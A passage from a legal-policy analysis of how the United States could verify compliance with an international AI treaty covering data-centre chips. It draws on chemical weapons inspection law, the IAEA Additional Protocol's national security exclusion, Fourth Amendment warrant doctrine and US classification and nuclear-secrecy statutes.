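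Unpaid dues have done the OPCW more measurable harm. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The organisation's new head warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. An AI inspectorate that depended on American money would be vulnerable in the same way, even if the president never refused an inspection.

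The record is also a poor guide to how often a president would use such a power under an AI treaty. The United States was giving up its chemical weapons and had few secret chemical sites to protect. Under an AI treaty, a president with a power copied from section 307 could have reason to use it in the first year.

### An exclusion written into the agreement

The United States took a different approach with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it report much more, including uranium mines and factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and let inspectors visit more places at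 short notice.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States and China as nuclear-weapon states, so neither had to accept the protocol. The United States volunteered, partly to show countries without nuclear weapons that American companies would share the burden. It accepted the whole model text but added a national security exclusion in Article 1. The protocol does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States, or to locations and information associated with them, and the United States alone decides what qualifies.

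Under the exclusion, officials can leave a protected site or fact out of the declaration. If inspectors later ask to visit a place where they would encounter protected work, the government can refuse, or use managed access to let them see part of it. The IAEA's board approved the agreement with this exclusion in it, so using it properly is not a breach, and other members already know the right exists. By contrast, a president who refused a CWC inspection under section 307 would have to defend the refusal to the other members of that treaty.

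Several agencies check the declaration before the United States submits it. Companies report to the Commerce Department, or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if they hold a nuclear licence. The Energy Department collects information from its own laboratories. The president had to give Congress the list of sites 60 days before the first declaration. He also had to certify that every agency with a security interest in a site had examined that site's entry, and that suitable measures would protect sensitive information during inspections.

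In 2009 the Government Printing Office accidentally posted that list, more than 260 pages long, online. Officials said the agencies had already reviewed it to protect anything of direct national security significance. The review therefore limited the damage from a leak that did not involve the IAEA. An AI declaration would need a similar check, because a list of hundreds of data centres could help a spy or saboteur even if no single entry was secret.

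When the Senate approved the protocol in March 2004, it attached two conditions. The president had to certify that, within 180 days of ratification, the rules for using the exclusion and managed access would be in place and the government would have finished assessing the vulnerability of sensitive sites. These conditions took time and money to meet, but they did not reduce the United States' obligations to the IAEA.

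Congress went further in the implementing act of 2006. It prohibited the government from declaring any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or opening one to IAEA inspection. The protocol allows the United States to exclude such sites, but the act requires it to. A president who wanted to declare one as a gesture of good faith would first need Congress to change the law. If Congress copied this rule for AI, the government might have to leave El Capitan off its declaration, even though the computer's location and chip count are already public.

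Even with the exclusion agreed in advance, the US protocol took more than ten years to take effect. The United States signed it in June 1998, and it took effect in January 2009. Much of the delay came before the Senate voted, since the president did not submit the protocol until 2002.

The IAEA exclusion would also be riskier in an AI treaty than it is in the nuclear system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit the United States from having nuclear weapons, so an excluded warhead laboratory can do its ordinary work without breaking the rules. An AI treaty might prohibit everyone from training models above a certain size. An excluded data centre with enough chips could then be used to train a banned model, and other members would have no right to check. The exclusion would be easier to justify if the treaty only required states to report their chips, or if it capped the number of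 chips that each state could exclude.

China would presumably want the same exclusion. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2002, is much narrower than the American one and mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. That suited a system designed to monitor those countries, but an AI treaty would most need to monitor the United States and China.

### Sites that nobody declares

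Suppose the Pentagon had 5,000 chips in a secret data centre and left it off the American declaration. If an AI treaty followed the CWC and covered every site, the omission would already be a violation. If China learned of the building, it could request a challenge inspection, although the request would reveal some of what its spies knew. The president could then refuse under a provision copied from section 307, but the treaty body would see the refusal, and other governments could take it into account when judging whether the US was complying.

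With an exclusion like the IAEA's, the omission could be legal. The treaty body would not know whether the United States had excluded one data centre or fifty, since the IAEA model does not require a count. If China discovered the building, the United States could answer that it was outside the agreement. The other members would have to accept that answer or argue that the work inside lacked direct national security significance, which they could not judge without seeing it.

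Syria's experience suggests that a government can keep a site secret for years even without a legal right to do so. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and inspectors spent the following decade questioning gaps in its declaration. In August 2025, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, chemical weapons experts from his government told the OPCW about another location. Inspectors learned of it because these experts no longer worked for the government that wanted it hidden. They visited the site in January 2026 with the new government's help. Some of the items there could count as chemical weapons that Syria should have declared, according to OPCW (2026).

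## When does the Fourth Amendment protect an AI facility used by the government?

A federal agency that owns and runs its own data centre has no Fourth Amendment right to keep inspectors out, because the amendment protects private parties against the government. Stockton (1992) reached this conclusion about chemical weapons inspections in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. At such a site, inspectors need neither a warrant nor evidence of a violation. The agency can consent to the inspection, and the president can order it to do so. Its employees keep some protection for their own phones and bags, but inspectors who come to count chips would have little reason to search those.

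A company keeps its Fourth Amendment rights when it works for the government, so it can refuse to let inspectors into its premises. This matters most when the government leases computing capacity from a cloud company, because the company owns both the building and the chips. At Livermore, where the government owns the site, the managing company could object mainly to searches of its own offices and papers.

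The inspectors would be foreigners employed by an international body, and the Constitution does not restrain foreign governments. Carnahan, in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991), argued that the Fourth Amendment therefore did not restrict their searches, just as it does not restrict searches by private individuals. Stockton disagreed, because an American statute would authorise the inspectors to enter and American officials would take part throughout. Congress cautiously required warrants in the 1998 implementing act.

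### What happens when the owner refuses

Before any inspection under the act, the government must ask the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason", according to the U.S. Code. They have four hours to answer. If they do not consent to a routine inspection in that time, the Commerce Department seeks an administrative warrant, under federal regulations in the eCFR. For a challenge inspection, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant.

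The administrative warrant comes from *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), in which a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one, but made it easy to get. The city had to show only that it chose what to inspect by reasonable standards, such as the type of building or the time since the last visit, and did not have to suspect the tenant of anything. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned away a federal workplace safety inspector, and the Court held that he too needed a warrant, which he could get on similar terms.

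Congress wrote these standards into section 305 of the act. To get an administrative warrant, the government must submit an affidavit showing, among other things, that the treaty is in force, that the site has a legal duty to report, and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure. For Schedule 3 plants, that procedure is a random draw weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each site. For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants, the affidavit must also show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection so far that year. If the affidavit is complete, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, normally after hearing only the government's side.

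An AI statute could use the same method. A treaty body could draw sites at random from the list of declared data centres, and a judge would check that it had followed the rules. There should also be enough time to get a warrant. For a Schedule 2 plant, the government gets 48 hours' notice, should tell the owner within six hours, and gives the owner four hours to answer, which leaves about 38 hours.

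But two of the act's requirements would cause problems if Congress copied them. The government can get an administrative warrant only for a site that has a duty to report under American law. If Congress required reports only above 1,000 chips, while the treaty's limit was 16 H100s, a company with 500 could refuse a routine inspection and no judge could issue an administrative warrant. The act is also designed for short visits. Each warrant must state when the inspection will end, and even a standing agreement between the government and the OPCW about a particular plant may not limit the owner's right to refuse. The ongoing access to AI facilities that Scher and colleagues want would need either different legislation or the owners' continued consent.

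### Could inspectors enter without a warrant?

The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in a few "closely regulated" industries, on the theory that anyone who goes into such a business expects frequent official visits. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve that interest, and the rules must limit the inspectors about as well as a warrant would.

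Supporters of the chemical weapons treaty hoped to use this exception. Stockton thought that existing law did not regulate chemical plants closely enough for the exception to apply, but that Congress could pass a statute that did. Rotunda (1998), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, replied that many of the places open to inspection, such as soap factories and private garages, were nothing like mines or gun shops. He added that the Supreme Court had recognised Dow Chemical's expectation of privacy inside its buildings.

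The argument that AI is a closely regulated industry is weaker still after *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. The Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. It also noted that in 45 years it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, even though cities had licensed and regulated them for generations.

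Data centres have a much shorter history of regulation than hotels, and most of the rules they follow, such as those on building safety, pollution and electricity, also apply to many other businesses. The government's best argument would be that frontier AI is dangerous, since the *Patel* majority stressed that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Congress could make findings about the risks of frontier AI and license large clusters. Lower courts might accept that argument, as at least one did for nuclear businesses. But if a treaty depended on it, a court could end the treaty's routine inspections in the first lawsuit, whereas getting an administrative warrant takes the government only some hours and paperwork.

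A president probably could not avoid the warrant requirement by citing national security either. As Rotunda noted, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1972, when the Nixon administration claimed the power to wiretap domestic groups without a court order.

### Challenge inspections and paragraph 41

A criminal search warrant is much harder to get. The government must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability based on specific facts, and must describe exactly what it wants to search and seize.

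In September 1996, before the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, a Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee when inspectors would need a warrant. In his testimony, *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), he expected most owners to consent. If the owner of a declared plant refused, he said, an administrative warrant would be enough, even for a challenge inspection, because the industry was heavily regulated and the owner knew that inspectors might come. Only an undeclared site might require a criminal warrant.

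The Senate wanted more protection than that. Its condition 28 required the president to certify that the government would get a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection conducted without consent. Clinton certified this in a message to Congress, and Congress put the same rule into section 305.

| Inspection without the owner's consent | Warrant needed, in the Justice Department's 1996 view | Warrant needed under section 305 |
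|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a declared site | Administrative | Administrative |
| Challenge inspection of a declared site | Administrative | Criminal |
| Challenge inspection of an undeclared site | Criminal, if an administrative warrant is unobtainable | Criminal |

The change matters because the treaty requires access that a judge might block by refusing a criminal warrant. The Justice Department argued that the United States would still be in full compliance with the treaty if the Fourth Amendment barred an inspection of an undeclared site. It relied on paragraph 41 of Part X of the Verification Annex, which lets a state take into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches when it grants access.

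Rotunda doubted that paragraph 41 offered so much protection, because it covers only challenge inspections, only a government can invoke it, and a state may not use it to hide a violation. He also objected that inspectors cannot tell whether a state is hiding something until they have looked. These are fair points about the text, but the Justice Department's reading is still more natural, because the paragraph would do very little if a state broke the treaty every time its constitution blocked a search.

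Section 305 creates a different problem for the department's argument. Suppose China requested a challenge inspection of a declared American data centre, the owner refused, and a judge found no probable cause. If the department was right in 1996, the Constitution would have allowed an inspection of a declared site on an administrative warrant. Only section 305, a statute, would have stopped it. Because paragraph 41 mentions only constitutional obligations, other members could argue that the United States had broken the treaty by choosing a stricter rule than its Constitution required. American lawyers could reply that, after *Patel*, a data centre is not closely regulated, and that the Constitution itself might require a criminal warrant when the inspection rests on suspicion. Neither side would have a clear precedent.

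Hersey and Ventura (1998) predicted in *Challenging Challenge Inspections* that the Justice Department would usually fail to meet the constitutional standard for a warrant. They would probably be right when the suspicion is about what a declared cluster is computing, because outsiders can see so little. Undeclared chips leave better evidence, such as sales records, power use and statements from former employees. But the government must give the judge the evidence or reasons that the accusing state provided. If China were the accuser, it would have to provide enough to persuade an American judge, which could expose its sources, or hope that American agencies had their own evidence and were willing to use it.

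A criminal warrant also requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken American law, which under section 305 means the implementing act. If an AI treaty banned large training runs only for governments, a judge would have no grounds for a warrant, so Congress would have to make it illegal for companies to hide chips or carry out banned runs.

Finally, under section 305 the government "may seek" a warrant after the owner refuses, but it does not have to. An administration that wanted to keep inspectors out of a leased data centre might therefore not need the national security exception. It could let the company refuse and then not apply for a warrant. Paragraph 41 would not excuse that, since no court would have found a constitutional obstacle.

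### Can the government write consent into its contracts?

The simplest way to avoid the warrant problem would be to require contractors to agree to inspections in advance. Stockton recommended this in a 1992 study, relying on *Zap v. United States* (1946), in which the Supreme Court held that a Navy contractor had given up his privacy claim over certain business records by agreeing to let the government inspect them. Stockton proposed a standard clause for contractors that handled the listed chemicals or did national security work, but warned that courts would expect a rational connection between the clause and the contract.

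Critics of the treaty attacked the idea. Moore warned that government contractors would lose the right to object and could face warrantless searches. Rotunda asked whether the government could also make tenants in public housing give up their rights in exchange for a flat.

Congress sided with the critics. Under section 102 of the act, nobody may be required to waive a constitutional right for the treaty's purposes as a condition of a federal contract or of "any benefit from the United States". Section 308 put a similar rule into procurement law, with one exception. An agency may still require a contractor to allow inspections that check whether it is performing the contract.

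If Congress copied these sections into an AI statute, the Pentagon could not require Amazon or Microsoft to admit treaty inspectors without a warrant as a condition of a cloud contract. Because section 102 covers any benefit, the government also could not demand advance consent in return for a grant or a lease of federal land. The Pentagon could still send its own staff to count the chips promised in a contract, and that count could help it prepare a declaration. But bringing foreign inspectors along would be hard to justify as a check on the contract.

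The government would have some ways around the rule. A company could consent to an inspection, and one that wanted good relations with its largest customer often would. The Pentagon could also buy the chips and put them in a government building, where no private owner could refuse, or lease a separate hall and run it itself. For chemical plants, BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* already defines a site mainly by who controls its operations, who may not be the owner. Under that test, a hall that the Pentagon operated inside a commercial building could be a government site, and the Pentagon could consent to its inspection. A hall that the cloud company operated for the Pentagon would still be the company's site.

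Without a rule like section 102, a court would probably uphold a narrow consent clause. The safest clause would cover only the rooms and machines that serve the government contract. A clause that opened all of a company's data centres to inspection because it sold the Pentagon some computing time would be much harder to connect to the contract.

### Objections that warrants may not answer

In Senate testimony reprinted in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), Berkeley law professor John Yoo based his objection on the Constitution's Appointments Clause rather than the Fourth Amendment. Under that clause, the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint the officers of the United States, and the most senior need the Senate's consent. The Supreme Court has held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is such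 an officer. Yoo argued that the OPCW's staff would exercise that authority when they chose and searched American sites. Because no American official had appointed them or could dismiss them, he argued, voters could not hold anyone responsible for abuses.

Yoo also suggested remedies. American officials could carry out the search while the inspectors watched and advised, or the president could appoint the inspectors as federal officers. To address the choice of sites, a federal judge with real power to refuse could issue a warrant for each search.

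The 1998 act adopted part of this. The State Department must authorise every inspection, federal employees accompany the team, and a judge's warrant is required if the owner refuses. The president can also refuse an inspection. That power weakens the treaty, but it helps here because it gives an elected American the final decision. However, the inspectors still carry out the inspection, and a judge who receives a complete affidavit for a routine inspection has little discretion to deny the warrant.

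The better reply is that the inspectors hold no American office. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court repeated that an officer must occupy a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority. An OPCW inspector who spends four days at a plant in Ohio does not fit that description. AI inspectors with permanent access to a data centre would look more like officers, particularly if they could order the operator to shut down a training run. A treaty could reduce that risk by letting inspectors observe and report and leaving any orders to American officials.

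Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported Yoo and went further on searches. In testimony to the same subcommittee, Pilon called the exception for closely regulated industries "pernicious to the core", because it lets the government avoid showing an independent judge why a particular search is justified. He also argued that Americans would lose their rights if Congress did not require real warrants, but that if it did, other countries could do the same and the inspections would become ineffective.

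Pilon's dilemma is more serious for challenge inspections than for routine ones, because the need for a criminal warrant could easily stop a challenge inspection, while a warrant that requires no suspicion hardly obstructs a routine visit. Even if an owner turns the inspectors away, the other treaty members learn of the refusal and can ask for other evidence.

Rotunda wanted Congress to require a criminal warrant for every search without consent, including routine ones. The Constitution does not require that under *Camara* and *Barlow's*. He also argued that the treaty's loopholes made its searches less reasonable. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that made political candidates take drug tests, partly because a candidate could pass by abstaining beforehand. Rotunda saw the same weakness in the rule that exempts private cars from checks at a site's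 exits, since a car boot could hold enough nerve agent to kill many people.

An opponent of an AI treaty could cite *Chandler* to argue that inspections would be ineffective because operators could delete files before inspectors arrive. But the Court objected mainly that Georgia had shown no real drug problem among its politicians. A treaty between the United States and China would presumably address a danger that both governments took seriously, and cheating is harder when inspectors count chips than when they read logs.

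### Compensation and the Bond case

A company that loses trade secrets through an inspection can sue the United States under the act. Carnahan explained that the company could not rely on action against the inspector because international officials normally have immunity for their official acts. To decide whether the company has made its initial case, the court considers factors including the value of the information and whether the same technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The last factor would be hard to apply to AI because rival developers often reach similar results within months of each other without theft.

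Rotunda argued that the inspectors' right of entry was itself a taking of property that required compensation, even if they stole nothing. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) gave this argument some support. The Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day. But the Court said that reasonable searches and ordinary health and safety inspections are generally not takings. Occasional visits to a data centre would probably qualify for that exception, though a permanent inspectors' office inside one might not.

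*Bond v. United States* (2014) is the Supreme Court's main decision on the chemical weapons act. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. All nine justices voted to reverse her conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly intended the act to reach a local assault, which states normally prosecute. The other three would have reversed on constitutional grounds.

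*Bond* did not overturn *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which lets Congress pass laws to carry out a valid treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power. Congress would hardly need the treaty power for an AI treaty, because it can already regulate large data centres as interstate commerce. *Bond* mainly means that Congress should state clearly which chips and people the implementing law covers, particularly if small clusters in universities or private homes could exceed the limit.

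### How often do owners refuse?

The government does not appear to publish a count of refusals or warrants. The act requires an annual report to Congress that covers the number and cost of inspections, the inspectors whom the United States rejected, and any company that claims to have lost a trade secret. The report need not cover refusals or warrants, so even a complete set of reports might not show how many there were.

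The limited evidence suggests that refusals are rare. BIS (2008) announced that the OPCW had completed 100 inspections of American industry with no reported loss of confidential business information, and credited successful interaction with the companies. A plant manager also gains little by refusing a routine inspection when a judge will almost certainly issue a warrant within a day or two. The criminal warrant remains untested because no state has requested a challenge inspection.

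The chemical industry had supported the treaty for years, and its secrets were often in processes that managers could leave out of the inspectors' tour. A frontier AI company might refuse inspections more often, particularly if its most valuable models ran on the chips inspectors wanted to see.

### Requiring companies to report

The Constitution gives a company much less protection against a demand for a report than against a search of its building. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may require a company to file reports if the agency has legal authority to ask, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. The government needs no warrant for such a demand because nobody enters the premises. Corporations also have no Fifth Amendment right to withhold records that might incriminate them.

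A demand for a data centre's location, chip count and power supply should easily meet this standard. A demand for customer records is legally riskier. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over monthly data on nearly all their hosts in the city, because it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. A duty to list every customer of a data centre could face the same challenge. A duty to identify only government customers would be narrower, though separate secrecy rules may cover that information.

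The larger obstacle is legal authority. The 1998 act provides it for chemicals, as the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) explains, but no equivalent statute exists for an AI treaty.

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of every large cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That is more than 6,000 times the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose.

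In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Trump's own AI order three days later did not replace the reporting duty. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to inventory their chips.

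A later president could try the Defense Production Act again, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty. Critics of Biden's order argued that the act was meant for military production and emergencies, and no court settled the question before Trump revoked the order. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. If a company asks the government to keep the information it reports confidential, the government may not disclose it unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. The government could therefore collect chip counts and still struggle to give them to an international inspectorate.

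Even an agency with authority to demand data can fail to get it if it mishandles the procedure. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, which collects energy statistics, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency process that skipped the usual public comment. An industry group and a mining company sued, a judge in Texas temporarily halted the survey, and within weeks the agency agreed to destroy the data it had received. The miners, who like AI companies ran buildings full of specialised chips, stopped the collection without needing to win a constitutional argument.

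## Which US secrecy laws stand in the way of the declaration itself?

Even when the government knows how many chips its agencies use, it needs legal authority to tell other countries. This is easy for many federal data centres, where the facts are unclassified or already public, but difficult for military, intelligence and nuclear weapons sites. Most of the secrecy rules for these sites come from an executive order, which a president can change, and the rest come from laws passed by Congress. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, describes the system as resting almost entirely on executive orders, with nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception.

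### Classification by executive order

The main rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. Officials mark information Confidential if its unauthorised release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. They must be able to describe the damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. Information about a military data centre could fit several of these, including military operations, cryptology, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of installations. A chip count gives some indication of capability, and an address helps anyone who wants to attack the building.

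The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has someone produce for it, so Amazon's list of its own chips does not become classified just because the Pentagon rents some of them. But the Pentagon can classify the fact that it rents a particular data hall.

The executive order on classification bars officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or to avoid embarrassment. If an AI treaty and its implementing act banned large training runs, an agency could not properly use classification to conceal one. But outsiders cannot enforce the order in court. The official who oversees the classification system can tell an agency to declassify information, and the agency can appeal to the president.

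The order's rule on compilations could also obstruct a declaration. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that deserves protection and that they do not reveal separately. Suppose 12 Air Force sites had each published a chip count. A single list would show the service's total computing power, and successive lists would show where it was growing. A foreign analyst could also estimate how many chips the list left out by subtracting its total from known chip sales to the Air Force. An agency could therefore approve every entry and still object to the whole list. As a partial remedy, the order directs officials to put a small classified portion of a document into a separate annex whenever practicable.

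Waiting for the secrecy to expire would not help. The default period is 10 years and officials can extend it to 25, by which time the chips would be obsolete.

Many of the people filling in a declaration would have no authority to decide what is secret. They would follow a classification guide, which lists the facts about a subject that officials must protect. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 new classification decisions and 49 million that applied earlier ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A president who wanted a declaration would have to get the guides rewritten first, or many employees would go on treating chip counts as secret. The number of AI secrets is also likely to grow, because *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order from June 2026, provides for classified benchmarking of AI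 models.

### Two ways to release a classified fact

The government can declassify a fact and may then tell anyone. Under the order, the official who classified the fact, or that official's successor or supervisor, can declassify it. The director of national intelligence can declassify information about intelligence sources and methods. The president can direct any of these people to declassify a fact, or can change the order.

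Presidents can also delegate their declassification power broadly. In July 2026 Trump said that one of his officials, Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A former official warned that this could expose hacking tools and get people killed. The legal limits of a president's own declassification power remain uncertain, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law.

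The second way is more useful for a treaty because the government can share a fact with a foreign state while keeping it classified. Under Executive Order 13526, the president can direct one agency to give another's classified information to a foreign government, even if the agency that produced it objects. The order defines "foreign government" to include an international organisation of governments. A president could therefore give the location of a secret data centre to China, or to a treaty body, without publishing it at home.

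The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* (2017), written days after reports that Trump had revealed classified intelligence to Russian officials, concluded that a president "more likely than not" is presumed to have the authority to disclose classified information to foreign agents. The main support is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court said that the president's authority over such information comes from the Constitution. But *Egan* was about the Navy's denial of a security clearance to a labourer, and the Court has suggested elsewhere that Congress could set its own classification procedures. A president would have a strong legal case for disclosure where Congress has been silent, but a weaker one where a statute forbids it.

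Officials need authorisation from the president or their agency head to disclose classified information in a declaration, because disclosing it without authorisation can be a crime. The staff who compile the declaration would therefore want written instructions. One statute bars federal employees from giving classified information to representatives of foreign governments unless the president or the head of their agency has authorised it. Another provides up to ten years in prison for giving secrets about codes or intercepted communications to anyone whom the president or an authorised agency head has not approved.

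The Pentagon and other departments normally follow the National Disclosure Policy when deciding whether to share classified military information with another government. Its criteria include whether the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does and whether the United States will benefit. China would be unlikely to meet the first criterion. But a president can make an exception, because the policy rests on presidential directives.

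Under a 2013 law, an official who approves the release of classified intelligence to the media, or to anyone who will publish it, must also report the decision to the congressional intelligence committees first. The Congressional Research Service noted that the law does not cover disclosures meant to stay confidential, so a confidential declaration would probably not require a report.

### Nuclear secrets

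Congress set separate rules for nuclear secrets in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act's term "Restricted Data" covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Such data is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it.

The number of chips in El Capitan, the weapons computer at Livermore, is not Restricted Data, but a record of their calculations could be, because it might reveal how a warhead works. The act therefore does little to hinder declaring a site's location and size, but it makes proving what the site is for much harder.

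Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the government may exchange Restricted Data with other nations only by routes that Congress has approved. The Energy Department decides whether to declassify the data, but it needs the Defense Department's agreement if the data is mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons. The president decides only if the two departments disagree, though he can press both secretaries or replace them.

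The departments can also move weapons data out of the Restricted Data category and protect it as ordinary defence information. Even then, the government may give it to another nation only under a formal cooperation agreement, so a president cannot avoid the act by having the data relabelled.

Congress added a provision for treaties in 1994. Under the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, the president may authorise the Energy Department to give another nation the data necessary for "the verification of a treaty". He must first find that sharing the data will promote the security of both countries without putting it at unreasonable risk. The two countries also need a cooperation agreement, which normally goes before Congress for 60 days of continuous session. Congress can block the agreement during that period by passing a joint resolution.

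That wording does not limit the route to nuclear treaties, although the purposes listed beside it all concern nuclear weapons and materials. It also mentions only "another nation", whereas the clause on sharing data for defence planning also covers regional defence organisations. Read literally, it would let the president give Restricted Data to China but not to an international inspectorate. The president could not change this, but Congress could do so with a one-sentence amendment.

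In 1992 Congress tried a simpler approach, allowing the president to publish Restricted Data about the American nuclear stockpile if the United States and the Soviet Union's successor states agreed to release such data reciprocally. Congress repealed this power when it created the 1994 route. A similar clause could suit an AI treaty, because it would allow the release of American figures only if China released its own.

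The government has used its declassification powers to release nuclear totals. In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the United States had 5,113 warheads in its stockpile as of the previous September, but it kept their designs secret. An AI declaration could likewise disclose a total while keeping the work done at the facilities secret.

### Intelligence agencies and special access programs

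The other secrecy statutes are weaker obstacles than they look, because they mostly protect agencies from the public and the courts.

The National Security Act makes the director of national intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods from "unauthorized disclosure". The director acts under the president's direction, so a declaration the president ordered would not be unauthorised. The duty matters more when a member of the public asks for records. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court relied on it to let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on its mind-control experiments.

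The National Security Agency Act of 1959 has broader wording. Under what is now section 3605 of Title 50, nothing in that act "or any other law" is to be read as requiring disclosure of the agency's functions or activities, with a few exceptions. This prevents others from forcing the agency to disclose information but does not prohibit it from doing so by choice, as it did when it acknowledged the Bluffdale data centre. A president who wanted to declare the number of chips at Bluffdale could order the agency to supply it.

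If Congress passed an AI act requiring "every federal agency" to report its chips to a national authority, the NSA could argue that section 3605 exempted it. A newer statute usually prevails over an older one, but courts are reluctant to find that a general law has repealed a specific one without saying so. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming section 3605 in the act. A similar statute for three other agencies, including the one that runs American spy satellites, already makes an exception for disclosures the president requires.

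Special access programs are secret projects that even people with a Top Secret clearance cannot enter without separate approval. The executive order reserves them for information under exceptional threat and requires officials to keep the number of people involved small. Section 119 of Title 10 requires the Pentagon to report on its special access programs to the congressional defence committees every year, and normally to give them 14 days' notice before it declassifies a program and makes information about it public. The section does not let the committees veto the release, but they could still cut the program's budget.

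A more practical problem is that the officials compiling the declaration might not know a program exists. If the State or Commerce Department ran the national authority, some of the authority's staff would need access to every program that used AI chips. Otherwise the authority would have to accept the defence secretary's word that the Pentagon's list was complete.

Laws that keep records from the public can make a declaration easier, because a government will be more willing to give a treaty body a list of its facilities if journalists cannot then obtain a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2026 the Pentagon sought a new power to withhold sensitive but unclassified records from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. The proposal could reduce what Americans learn about military data centres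 without affecting what the government may tell China.

### What the Senate required for intelligence

The Senate can add its own secrecy rules when it approves a treaty. In condition 5 of its resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention, it barred the government from giving intelligence to the OPCW until the president certified that procedures were in place to protect the sources and methods behind it.

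The condition requires that, under those procedures, the United States offer the OPCW advice on vetting OPCW staff and handling confidential material. Officials must also determine that a leak would cause "no more than minimal damage" to national security and remove anything that could reveal an intelligence source or method. The intelligence agencies must jointly approve each release, even if officials have edited it thoroughly.

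The director of central intelligence, who then headed the intelligence agencies, could waive these rules by certifying to Congress that a disclosure was in the country's vital national security interests. He had to do this separately for each disclosure or document and could not delegate it. The president must report to the intelligence committees at least twice a year on what the United States has shared, and must report any leak within 15 days of learning of it.

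The condition mainly affects the evidence the United States can offer when it accuses another country. Under an AI treaty, a similar rule would slow the transfer of satellite images or intercepted messages that pointed to a hidden Chinese data centre.

The condition could also affect the American declaration, because the resolution does not define "intelligence information". A list of chemical weapons depots clearly did not qualify, but an intelligence agency could argue that the address of its own data centre does, because it reveals how the agency works. If that argument succeeded, the damage test would be very hard to meet, since by definition releasing a Secret fact could cause serious damage and releasing even a Confidential one could cause some. The agency's entries would then need a waiver, perhaps with every update. To avoid this, senators could state that the condition does not apply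 to declarations.

### How the United States released its chemical weapons figures

The United States has had to disclose a once-secret military inventory before. The Army had long acknowledged that it stored chemical weapons at eight sites in the continental United States and on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. It published each site's share of the stockpile, including roughly 42 percent at Tooele, Utah, but classified the total. Anyone who learned the tonnage at one site could therefore have calculated the rest.

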